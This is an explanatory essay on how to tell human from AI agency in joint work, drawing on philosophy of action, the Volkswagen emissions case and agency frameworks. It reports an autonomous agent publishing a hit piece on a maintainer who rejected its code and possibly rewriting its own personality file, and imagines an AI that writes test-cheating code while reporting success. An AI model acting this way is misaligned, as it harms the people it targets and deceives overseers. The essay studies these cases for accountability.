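# Telling human agency from AI agency in joint outputs and decisions

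## What agency is, and how an AI system can have part of it

Agency is the capacity to act. People exercise it when they cook a meal, sign a lease or start an argument, but philosophers and engineers disagree about whether machines ever do. The disagreement now matters in practice because companies give software whole tasks, where they once gave it single commands. An AI system may compare prices, choose a supplier, place the order and write up the reasons, while a person sets the task and approves the result. If the order turns out badly, or unexpectedly well, somebody has to work out what the person did and what the machine did. This is called attribution, which means identifying who or what an output or decision comes from.

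The word "agency" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agency is almost everywhere, because any two things in a causal relationship act on each other, as acid acts on metal. In the narrow sense, only beings that act intentionally have agency. The narrow sense goes back to Aristotle and Hume, and its modern form owes most to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson around 1960.

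### The standard theory of action

The standard theory, as philosophers now call it, began with a 1963 paper by Davidson, which he reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, such as wanting to do them, valuing them or feeling obliged to do them, and believes that this particular action is of that kind. He called this attitude and belief together the primary reason for the action, and claimed that they also cause it.

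His example is a light switch. A woman comes home, wants the light on, believes that flipping the switch will turn it on, and flips it. Her desire and belief together cause her hand to move, and they are also her reason for moving it. Unknown to her, a prowler outside notices the light and learns that somebody is home. Davidson counted flipping the switch, turning on the light, lighting the room and alerting the prowler as one action under four descriptions. The action was intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the prowler". Alerting the prowler was still something she did, because on Davidson's account a person is the agent of an event if she did it intentionally under at least one description.

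Davidson argued that reasons are causes, since someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. An office worker may want to annoy a colleague, know that leaving early will annoy him, and leave early only to catch a train. The worker's wish to annoy makes sense of the act but doesn't explain it. The example counts against the view, held by many philosophers of the time under Wittgenstein's influence, that a reason explains an act simply by making sense of it. Davidson saw no good way to account for acting because of a reason without causation.

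An agent's beliefs and desires can cause an event without making it an action. In a 1973 essay, Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause him to do so, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. To exclude such cases, the theory needs a qualification missing from the 1963 paper: an event is an action when the agent's beliefs and desires cause it *in the right way*.

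Nobody has spelled out "the right way" to general satisfaction, and Davidson despaired of doing so. Some deviant chains are easier to handle than the climber's. In an example Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a gunman fires at someone and misses widely, but the noise panics some wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The usual treatment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, is to compare the events with the agent's plan, and here the man did not die in the way the gunman had planned. The climber's case has no standard solution. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop proposed that his movement lacks the sensitivity to intention found in normal action. In a normal action, a different intention would have led to a correspondingly different movement, whereas nerves loosen a grip regardless of the details of what the climber had in mind. *Action,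 Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) proposes giving up the causal theory and starting from the agent's control over what he does. Most of the field has not followed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action describes the causal view as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. The climber's case matters for attribution because it shows that a person may want an outcome, and that wanting it may help cause it, without the person having brought it about on purpose.

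Davidson's early work did not treat intentions as separate states. To act with an intention was to act from a suitable desire and belief. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that this leaves out planning. I can rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today even if I know I can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Intentions settle what to do so that other plans can build on them, so they have to be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs. An intention in this sense is a commitment to a goal or plan that guides and limits later choices. Davidson later gave up the reduction to desire and belief and came to think of intending as the basic notion on which the others depend, but Sinhababu still defends the reduction in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*.

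### Causal agency and intentional agency

In another of Davidson's examples, a man spills his coffee. He may have meant to spill it. He may have mistaken it for tea and meant to spill the tea, in which case spilling the coffee is his action, but not an intentional one. Or somebody may have jogged his hand, in which case he has not acted, even though the coffee would have stayed in the cup if his hand had not been there. In this last case he has only causal agency, which means making a difference to what happens, with or without a purpose. The man who mistakes his coffee for tea has intentional agency, which means acting because of one's own beliefs, desires and intentions.

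Johnson and Verdicchio (2019), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, apply a similar distinction to machines. They start from the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which software in diesel cars reduced emissions during official tests. The cars passed because of the software, but it was people who intended to deceive the regulators. Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "triadic agency" for such combinations of the causal agency of artifacts and the intentional agency of humans.

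No one seriously doubts that AI systems have causal agency, which even a thermostat has. The dispute is about whether they have intentional agency, and the vocabulary of computer science is a poor guide to that question. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that the conditions for agency are much looser in AI research than for human beings. One well-known textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. In industry, an "AI agent" is a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A product can fit that description without being an agent in the philosophical sense.

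### Tools, partial agents and full agents

Some writers classify such a system as either a tool or an actor. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) calls it a tool because its purposes come from outside and any randomness in its output results from a decision by its developers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a system that generates a picture or an essay on request a tool, but it considers AI agents actors because they can accomplish complex goals independently on people's behalf. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first depends on where the goal comes from and the second on who chooses the steps. In current systems, the goal mostly comes from a person, while the system chooses many of the steps.

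It helps to distinguish partial agents from both tools and full agents. A tool carries out steps that its user has chosen, as a spreadsheet does when it sorts freight quotes by price. A full agent, such as a competent adult, sets and revises its own ends, chooses the means to them, and acts because of its own beliefs, desires and intentions. A partial agent has only some of these capacities. Today it is usually a system that chooses the means to goals set by others. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe AI agents similarly: for now, people mostly specify the goals, and the system is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. For example, a driverless car decides when to change lanes on the way to a destination its passenger has chosen.

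It is unclear whether a system that never picks its own goals can be an agent, even in part. At a symposium in May 2026, reported by Facal (2026) in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agency means pursuing one's own ends, and that the goals of AI agents are still assigned from outside. Jeff Sebo, another philosopher on the panel, warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, whom biology and upbringing also shape. His warning has some force, since a freight clerk also gets her targets from her employer, and we still say that she chooses the carriers. But the clerk has made the target her own, for reasons such as her salary or pride in the job, and she could refuse it. It is much less clear that a machine ever adopts a goal in this way. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a study of deception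 in language models, experiments can give evidence that an objective causes a model's behaviour, but the objective may have come entirely from the instructions, and no known experiment on deceptive behaviour shows that it belonged to the model.

A more radical objection is that the machine does not choose the means either. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the system then draws one. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this is neither choice nor authorship, because reasons do not guide the outputs and the model does not own them as commitments. If Keshet is right, a partial agent is a complicated kind of tool. Chai and Railton require much less for agency. They argue that even a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the plan of a room and starts up to check for dust differs from a speck of dust blowing around the room, because the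 best explanation of the robot's movements refers to a task. At the symposium, Xabier Barandiaran disagreed on different grounds from Keshet's, arguing that current AI systems may be intelligent without being agents because, unlike living things, they do not maintain themselves or have anything at stake.

I don't expect this dispute to end soon, but much of the work of attribution can be done without settling it. All sides can agree on which steps a person picked and which the system picked, and that is enough to call something a partial agent in the sense defined here. Whether the system has real beliefs and intentions when it picks is a further question. The answer depends partly on whether one accepts the "intentional stance", the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well.

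### One decision, four questions

The following case is constructed and does not describe a real incident.

A buyer tells an AI agent to cut freight costs by 10% by Friday. The agent picks a carrier, signs a one-year contract and drafts a memo justifying the choice. The buyer spends four minutes reading the memo and signs it, but the carrier turns out to be unlicensed.

The buyer is the system's user. The company that put the system to work is its deployer, and whoever built it is its developer. When the licence problem comes to light, someone will ask who did this, and may be asking any of four things:

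- What made a difference to the company's ending up with this carrier?
- Who meant it to happen, and under what description?
- Whose work is the memo?
- Who should answer for the result?

These are questions about cause, intention, authorship and responsibility, and answering one does not answer the others. We can consistently say that the system picked the carrier, nobody intended to hire an unlicensed one, the memo has no author in the full sense, and the company is responsible for all of it.

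The outcome has at least two but-for causes, meaning things without which it would not have happened. Without the buyer's instruction there would have been no search, and without the system's choice there would have been a different carrier or none. The buyer's signature is harder to classify, because it changed nothing if the contract would have stood without it.

Whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described. Davidson imagined a traveller bound for London, England, who boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. He intentionally boards the plane marked "London" but does not intentionally board a plane to Ontario, although he boards only once. In the same way, the buyer intentionally approved a cheaper carrier but not an unlicensed one, although there was only one signature. Signing was a genuine action, however hasty. List (2025), in *Can AI systems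 have free will*, contrasts a sleepwalker with a competent adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances, and a buyer who reads for four minutes and signs is like the adult. The system's part is less clear. The memo contains reasons that fit the choice of carrier, but, as with the office worker and the train, they may not be the reasons that produced it.

The memo also raises a question of authorship, which is separate from the question of who made the decision. The system wrote the sentences and the buyer signed them. No one is puzzled when a manager signs a letter that an assistant wrote, because the assistant is clearly a writer and the manager clearly adopts the text. On Keshet's view, the system is not an author, and a buyer who wrote none of the argument and reviewed it in four minutes has a weak claim to be one.

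Davidson remarked that we typically attribute agency to accuse someone, and intention to excuse or justify. A buyer who says "I signed it, but I had no idea about the licence" admits to the act but pleads lack of intention as an excuse. The excuse may fail, since people often answer for what they carelessly let happen. Showing that the machine had intended the contract wouldn't help the buyer much either. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that the law treat some AI conduct as intentional for specific legal purposes, without making the system a person, and leave responsibility with human beings. A responsibility gap would arise if someone should answer for a harm but neither the buyer nor anyone else met the usual conditions for blame.

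## Dividing joint work into goal, means, execution and approval

The first step in attribution is to divide an output or decision into four parts and ask who was behind each:

- Goal: who decided what the work was for?
- Means: who chose the way to reach the goal?
- Execution: who or what carried out the steps?
- Approval: who accepted the result, or could have stopped it?

Each part may belong to the user, the deployer, the developer, the system or someone else, such as a manager who gave the user a target. Several of them can share a part, and sometimes a part belongs to no one, as when a payment leaves an account automatically without anyone's approval. Some joint work is hard to divide this way because the person and the system form the goal together as they work.

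*Behind the Paper*, an introduction to a 2026 article on "co-agency" between people and AI, divides the work differently, into initiative, decision scope, oversight and responsibility attribution. That list suits an organisation planning how to delegate, since it can decide in advance who will be responsible for what. When someone is reconstructing a past decision, it is safer to leave responsibility out until the facts are known. A company can be responsible for a choice that none of its employees made, and naming the company too early may hide that a machine made it.

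### Triadic agency

In Johnson and Verdicchio's triadic agency, a user wants to achieve something and delegates the task, a designer accepts the task and makes an artifact for it, and the artifact does the physical or computational work. Their "user" is whoever commissions the artifact, such as a company's management, and need not be the person who operates it.

They argue that what people intend and what the artifact causes interact, so listing them separately isn't enough. The available technology also shapes what people intend. For example, an engineer can plan to cheat a test with software only if software can recognise the test.

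The three roles correspond roughly to goal, means and execution. None of them covers approval, although approval mattered a great deal in the Volkswagen case.

### The Volkswagen case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* takes its history of the case from the charging documents and the statement of facts. In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began to design a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter emissions limits were about to take effect. The company planned to advertise the cars as "clean diesel", and its management considered the project an important strategic goal. The people running the project realised that they could not build an engine that met the limit on nitrogen oxides and also attracted enough buyers, so they decided to use software to cheat on the emissions test.

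American regulators test cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stands still, and publish the driving pattern in advance. Volkswagen's software recognised this pattern and ran the car in a mode that met the emissions limit. On the road, the software cut back the emissions controls, and the car gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Disagreements about the project came up at a meeting led by the head of engine development, who authorised the project knowing that the cars could pass only with the software. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with the software in the United States.

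The software needed approval more than once. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. They explained the software to two senior managers, who both encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014, engineers changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. The engineers also added a check of the steering wheel's angle to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen installed the change through software updates and told regulators and customers that the updates would improve durability and emissions.

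In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements that differed sharply between the road and the dynamometer. Volkswagen employees gave regulators innocent-looking technical explanations for more than 18 months before the company admitted to the software in September 2015. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 to three felony counts, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*.

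In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud (Euronews, *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal*, 2025). The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison, the former head of drive electronics received two years and seven months, and the other two received suspended sentences. All four could still appeal. The trial of the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, was still suspended because of his ill health (Fortune, 2025).

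On this evidence, management set the goal of a diesel car that would sell in America and meet American standards. Engineers chose the means, the software did the cheating in each car, and the head of engine development approved it. What top management knew is less clear. Johnson and Verdicchio report management's claim that the engineers decided to cheat on their own, allegedly because they were afraid to tell their superiors that they could not meet the goal. If that is true, top management set a goal and created a climate that made cheating likely, but did not choose to cheat.

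The case also shows that the division between goal and means depends on which decision is being examined. The software was a means of selling cars for the people running the project, but a programmer who had to write it had the goal of fooling the test. An investigator therefore has to specify the decision before asking who set its goal.

### An AI in the engineers' place

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI that can design software. Management tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports that it has succeeded, and the car passes. The regulator later discovers that the AI's code works in essentially the same way as the original cheating software.

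The AI is now the designer, but Johnson and Verdicchio hold that it has only causal agency, because it is software running on a computer. On their view it cannot be malicious or negligent, since both require intentions. Management is the only member of the triad with intentions, so it is responsible. What it is responsible for depends on what it was thinking when it delegated the task.

To find that out, they go back to the earlier triad that produced the AI. Management was again the user, and human software engineers were the designers. Management may have asked for a system that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. Or the engineers may have disregarded an instruction to keep the system within the law, or never asked whether it would work in areas where legal limits applied. If another AI had built this one, the investigation would go further back until it reached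 people who had delegated something.

Two claims support this conclusion. The first is that computation differs in kind from intention, although Johnson and Verdicchio concede they have no decisive evidence against the opposite view. The second is that responsibility exists to make people behave better, so it belongs with those who can make harm less likely. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, because even if an AI did have intentions, blaming it would have little point if blame did nothing to prevent further fraud.

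Their scenario is no longer futuristic. In early 2026 someone told an AI agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, and left it to choose the projects and write the code. This was the agent that later published an attack on Scott Shambaugh. The rule that responsibility stays with humans is a proposal about where blame does some good, so no such case could refute it, but this one makes the rule harder to apply. In the imagined Volkswagen case, everyone knows who delegated the task. The 2026 agent's operator remained anonymous, and reported switching between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

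The designer's role was also split among several parties. Different people built the models and the agent software, the operator set the agent up, and the agent could rewrite the file that described its own personality. *The bot that bit back* (2026), an analysis of the case by the German research institute HIIG, lists as candidates for responsibility those who trained the model, those who deployed the agent and those who designed the environment in which it published. Tracing the harm back leads to people in each of these groups, each of whom may have made only a small, ordinary decision. Someone who accepts Johnson and Verdicchio's rule can therefore still be unable to name anyone at fault.

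The wording of the goal matters more when a machine chooses the means. The cheating code succeeded only because management asked for a car that passed the test rather than one that stayed within the emissions limits. A human engineer would have known without being told that cheating was illegal, but an instruction that relies on such knowledge may not be enough for an AI. Management itself left the law out of the instruction, and investigators can see the omission in the prompt.

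### What records can settle

The prompt, together with any standing instructions from the operator or deployer, is usually the best evidence of the goal. An action log lists each command the system ran and when, so it is good evidence of execution. It is also evidence of means if it includes the options the system considered and rejected. An edit history separates the text a person typed from the text the system inserted. Evidence of approval includes signatures, permission settings and the time a reviewer spent with a document open.

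A product's behaviour is also evidence. The West Virginia researchers discovered without Volkswagen's files that the cars polluted more on the road than in tests. But exhaust measurements couldn't show who had chosen the software. To find that out, prosecutors had to reconstruct meetings and conversations, and Volkswagen had destroyed some of the documents.

A prompt records only what the goal was when the person wrote it. An agent that works for hours forms sub-goals that can change. It might start by correcting errors in a program and end up trying to get its corrections accepted. An investigator has to infer the change from the agent's actions if it keeps no written plan, and any reasons it does write down may not be the real ones, as with the memo in the freight case.

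If a person pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot, the edit history may list the person as the author of every word. Review times are mainly useful for showing that someone did not read something. A reviewer who had a 30-page contract open for ten seconds did not read it, but a reviewer may also leave it open for an hour while doing something else. A signature is even weaker evidence, because people sign things they have not read.

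Better design could fill some of these gaps. In February 2026 the American standards body NIST announced an initiative on AI agents that prioritises identity, authorisation and security, according to *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents on an isolated server. Reliable records of identity and authorisation would make it easier to find out whose agent acted and who allowed it, but they would not reveal whether the person who gave permission had thought about the consequences.

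### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, as Willison (2026) described, an account with the username crabby-rathbun offered the project a minor speed improvement. An agent called MJ Rathbun was behind the account. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an autonomous agent designed to run on a person's own computer. Shambaugh rejected the code because the project required a human contact who could take responsibility for each contribution. The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. 404 Media reported that the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code because AI agents were unwelcome.

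In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered two explanations for the attack. Someone might have told the agent to retaliate, either in a message or in its "soul" file, the plain-text document that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. Or the agent might have started with harmless instructions and arrived at the attack on its own, since it could edit its soul file while running.

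The public record is good evidence about execution. Shambaugh used data from GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, and found 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack coming eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept this up, so a program was probably carrying out the steps. The data are much weaker evidence about the goal, because an operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those hours. Shambaugh also sorted the activity by time of day, but much of it responded to other people, so the pattern probably reflected their habits more than the agent's.

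The operator then came forward anonymously and described the project as a kind of social experiment. The operator said that the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs, and that most of the operator's messages were a few words long, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after the attack.

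If the operator was telling the truth, a person set the broad goal, the agent chose the attack as a means and carried it out, and nobody approved the post. But telling the agent not to ask was itself a decision about approval, because the operator gave up the chance to stop such a post without knowing there would be one.

The operator also published the soul file. It contained the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but the operator did not know when these lines first appeared or changed. A complete edit history might have shown whether the operator or the agent wrote them. Without one, Shambaugh had to rely on style. The misspelt line "Your a scientific programming God!" sounded human to him, while many other lines looked like AI writing.

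He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and he was well informed but also the target. He acknowledged that the operator might have made up the story and that he had no logs of anything the agent did outside GitHub. The agent's own statements were no help, because it said both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself and written that guidance.

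The exact explanation matters a great deal for attribution, because it determines whether the operator meant to harm Shambaugh or was careless with a machine that harmed him. Shambaugh thinks it matters less than many people assume, because harassment has become easy either way, and that is a reasonable view for someone worried about the next attack.

### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and became famous for posts about machine consciousness, hostility to humanity and a religion based on crustaceans. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) investigated how far people were behind those posts. Shambaugh cited the study in support of the 5%, taking it to show that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the site's activity, but the study did not measure that share.

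Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, which wakes each agent on a regular cycle, in this case every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person who stepped in to prompt it would disturb the rhythm. To measure this, Li used the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval

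Suppose one account posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, which gives a CoV of about 0.2. Another posts at intervals of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 6 minutes and 15.6 hours. Its mean interval is also four hours, but its CoV is well over 1. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted at least five times, the minimum for the method. The method classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. The figure Shambaugh cited is therefore the share of classifiable accounts with irregular timing, not of activity, and it doesn't show that people were posing as bots. Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral themes. Three came from accounts with irregular timing, and none from a clearly regular one.

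Irregular timing does not by itself show human influence. Li had no accounts already known to be autonomous or human-influenced on which to test the method, and found no significant link between an account's timing and either the content of its posts or the profile of its owner. The main check on the method was an outage. A security breach took Moltbook offline on January 31, and agents needed new credentials after the restart on February 3. Li reports that human-influenced accounts came back first, since 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and says this was because automatic agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. These explanations contradict each other, so the outage is weak support for the method.

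The outage, which Li puts at 44 hours, creates a further problem because it would leave a long gap in the record of any account that posted both before and after it. Twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours give a CoV above 1.4. Unless the calculation excludes the gap, a perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced.

Other evidence from Moltbook supports this. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the site's most active accounts and found irregular timing in 99 of them, although they were plainly automated. Most had a median interval of less than four minutes between actions, and the busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because *Form Without Function* included comments, which Li left out because agents often comment in reaction to others. Still, irregular timing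 is not enough to identify a person.

Moltbook's "agent" label was also unreliable. Li reports that security researchers traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that journalists found a flaw that let people post as any agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of Moltbook, did not verify that all the accounts in its data were non-human.

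Even a reliable timing test would only identify what triggered each post. An operator could tell an agent to promote a cryptocurrency every time it ran, and its posts would appear as regularly as those of an agent without that instruction. The agent would make the posts, but the operator would have set the goal.

### The freight contract

In the constructed freight case, the agent produced a contract and a memo. The contract caused the damage, so it should be divided first.

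| Part | Who did it | Evidence to look for | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The buyer, who asked for a 10% saving by Friday | The prompt and the deployer's standing instructions | Whether the agent turned "10% cheaper" into "as cheap as possible" |
| Means | The agent, which chose the carrier and the one-year term | The log of its searches and the quotes it compared | Why it preferred this carrier |
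| Execution | The agent, which signed the contract | The log of the signing | Whether the buyer knew that the agent could commit the company for a year |
| Approval | The deployer, if it let the agent sign without asking; the buyer, who signed the memo afterwards | Permission settings, time stamps and the time spent on the memo | What the buyer understood |

The agent signed the contract before the buyer saw the memo. Unless the company could still cancel, the approval that counted was therefore the earlier decision to let the agent sign contracts without asking. In that case, the deployer had done much the same as MJ Rathbun's operator, who told that agent not to ask.

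To find out how the company ended up with an unlicensed carrier, an investigator would check the log to see whether the agent had looked up the carrier's licence. If the agent looked and found no licence, it went ahead despite having that information. If it never looked, the investigator would check whether the deployer had given it access to a register of licences or told it to use only licensed carriers. The buyer's prompt covered the price and the deadline but left out the licence, just as the managers in the imagined Volkswagen case left out the law.

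The four minutes the buyer spent on the memo are harder to interpret. At about 250 words a minute, the buyer could have read 1,000 words. That would cover a two-page memo, but the buyer could still have learned nothing about the licence, because the memo was there to justify the choice. If the memo was twenty pages long, the buyer signed it without reading most of it.

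## Judging how far the system is an agent

In the freight case, the AI agent chose a carrier and signed a contract. A vending machine also completes a sale without asking anyone, but few people would describe the two in the same terms. An agency profile makes the difference explicit by rating a system separately on several abilities instead of classifying it as an agent or not.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, explained why a yes-or-no verdict is of little use here. On the narrow definition that goes back to Davidson, an agent needs mental states of its own, and Longin concluded that no AI system qualifies. On a broad definition, nearly all of them do. Longin's example of a broad definition comes from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, who set three conditions for minimal agency:

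- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is itself the source of changes in how it interacts with those surroundings.
- Normativity: it makes these changes according to goals or norms that it generates itself.

Longin argued that every AI system meets all three conditions, since every one has a goal such as reducing errors or maximising a reward. But the normativity condition requires a system to generate its own goals, and programmers usually supply them. Longin's complaint is still fair, because a definition that admits every AI system or none is no use for distinguishing a program that sorts invoices from one that negotiates with suppliers.

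### Dung's five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposed five dimensions in 2024: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Each has lower and higher levels.

A system has minimal goal-directedness if it seeks certain states in many different situations and restores them when something disturbs them. To decide whether a system has such goals, Dung uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Bacteria that swim away from poison pass this test. So does a chess program, which is easier to predict if we assume it wants the opponent's queen. A pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking any state.

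High goal-directedness depends on how the system selects its actions. It has to represent the value of each possible outcome separately from the chance that an action will produce it, and then choose the action with the highest expected value:

expected value of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × value of the outcome)

Suppose one carrier has a 90% chance of saving $10,000 and a 10% chance of failing, which would cost $20,000, while another is certain to save $5,000. A system that chooses by expected value picks the first carrier, whose expected value is $7,000. If the cost of failure rises to $50,000, that value falls to $4,000 and the system switches at once. A system under habitual control has learned only that picking the riskier carrier tends to turn out well, so it keeps doing so until bad results retrain it. Psychologists test for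 the same difference in animals by teaching a rat to press a lever for food, making it associate that food with illness, and then checking whether it presses less even before the lever delivers any more food.

A system has minimal autonomy if it can start acting without someone else setting it going, as every animal can but a television can't. High autonomy also requires the system to rely more on what it learns than on what its designer built in. A cat scores high because it acquires new preferences during its life. Dung takes this test from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that other researchers still rely on it. The test is hard to apply to a language model, which learned nearly everything it knows, but from texts its developer chose. The model's internal settings also usually stay fixed once people start using it.

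Efficacy is the ability to change the world without someone else's help. A system has none if it only gives information to a person who then acts. It has some if it acts while a person supervises and corrects it, and a high level if it achieves its goals in the physical world with no help or monitoring. Dung accepts the awkward consequence that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have less agency on this dimension, although they score highly on the other four.

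Planning begins when a system learns to be sensitive to instrumental value, pursuing something because it will make something else possible later. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system with numerical rewards, can produce this sensitivity because it favours the largest total reward over time, even if that means passing up a reward now. Dung excludes hard-wired sequences, so a washing machine running through its cycle does not count as planning. At the high end, a system makes coherent plans over long periods.

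Intentionality, the ability to act for reasons, is the most demanding dimension, and Dung marks its levels less sharply. It starts with states that work like beliefs, which the system can combine with different goals and revise when new evidence comes in. At the highest level, the system also reflects on its reasons and accepts or rejects them. Dung's only examples of this level are humans and perhaps some intelligent animals. Whether AI systems have real beliefs is a separate dispute.

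A system must be goal-directed to count as an agent at all. A robot that picks its movements at random may start itself and push things around, but Dung does not count it as an agent because its movements serve no purpose. Among goal-directed systems, the other four dimensions can vary independently, so two systems cannot always be ranked. Strictly speaking, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

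### Chai and Railton's seven capacities

Chai and Railton, who wrote their paper in May 2025 and updated it in July 2026, also describe each agent as a point in a space with several dimensions. They list seven capacities:

- Representation: detecting features of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
- Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and using internal resources to pursue them.
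- Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
- Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria.
- Planning and self-monitoring: working out and carrying through sequences of actions.
- Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
- Autonomy: using the other six without outside control.

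Dung's high level of goal-directedness roughly combines representation, expectation and decision-making. Chai and Railton do not list efficacy separately, and they put self-reflection, emotion and self-regulation by norms on a further list of abilities found in more sophisticated agents. Their example of an agent with a low profile of abilities is a sponge larva, which has only a forerunner of a nervous system and cannot plan, but swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef.

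The longer list is better for finding where a decision went wrong. The freight agent may never have registered that the carrier had no licence (a failure of representation). It may have registered the fact but given it no weight when comparing carriers (a failure of expectation). Or it may have skipped a check in its own plan (a failure of self-monitoring). Dung's list is better for judging how much damage the agent could do, because it includes efficacy, which covers whether the agent could sign a contract at all.

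### Degrees and thresholds

A profile without a cut-off is awkward to use in a rule about "AI agents". Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, uses both a cut-off and a profile. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep track of its environment's state between interactions. Bent then grades the systems that qualify on environmental interaction, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner qualifies. It does fairly well on coherence over time, because it stores maps and a cleaning history, and worst on learning. Basic chatbots don't qualify, and language models with tools are borderline, depending on how engineers have connected the tools.

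Bent and Dung disagree about whether a basic chatbot is an agent. Dung ascribes to large language models the goal of predicting text accurately, and treats this as enough for minimal goal-directedness and therefore minimal agency. But the two could agree on all the relevant facts, including that the chatbot waits for input and changes nothing by itself. An investigator would learn nothing new about the chatbot by reclassifying it. If a rule needs a threshold, it would be safer to base it on the ability that matters, such as spending money without approval, than on whether the system counts as an "agent".

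*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers finer scales for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The autonomy scale runs from 0 to 5 and is adapted from the one engineers use for driverless cars. At level 3, a system does most tasks itself but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At level 4, it does everything itself in certain circumstances. The freight agent moves roughly from level 3 to level 4 when its deployer lets it sign contracts without asking, although the underlying model is the same.

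Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it works in, which may be simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the system affects the world only through people. A system with small effects on physical things ranks the same as one with moderate effects through people. An agent that signs contracts online fits none of these environments well, because it needs no human go-between, handles no physical object and makes commitments that nobody can simply reset. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the scale is a rough guide and stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. An investigator should therefore profile the whole system, including its software, tools and permissions, as it was on the day in question.

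### Three systems compared

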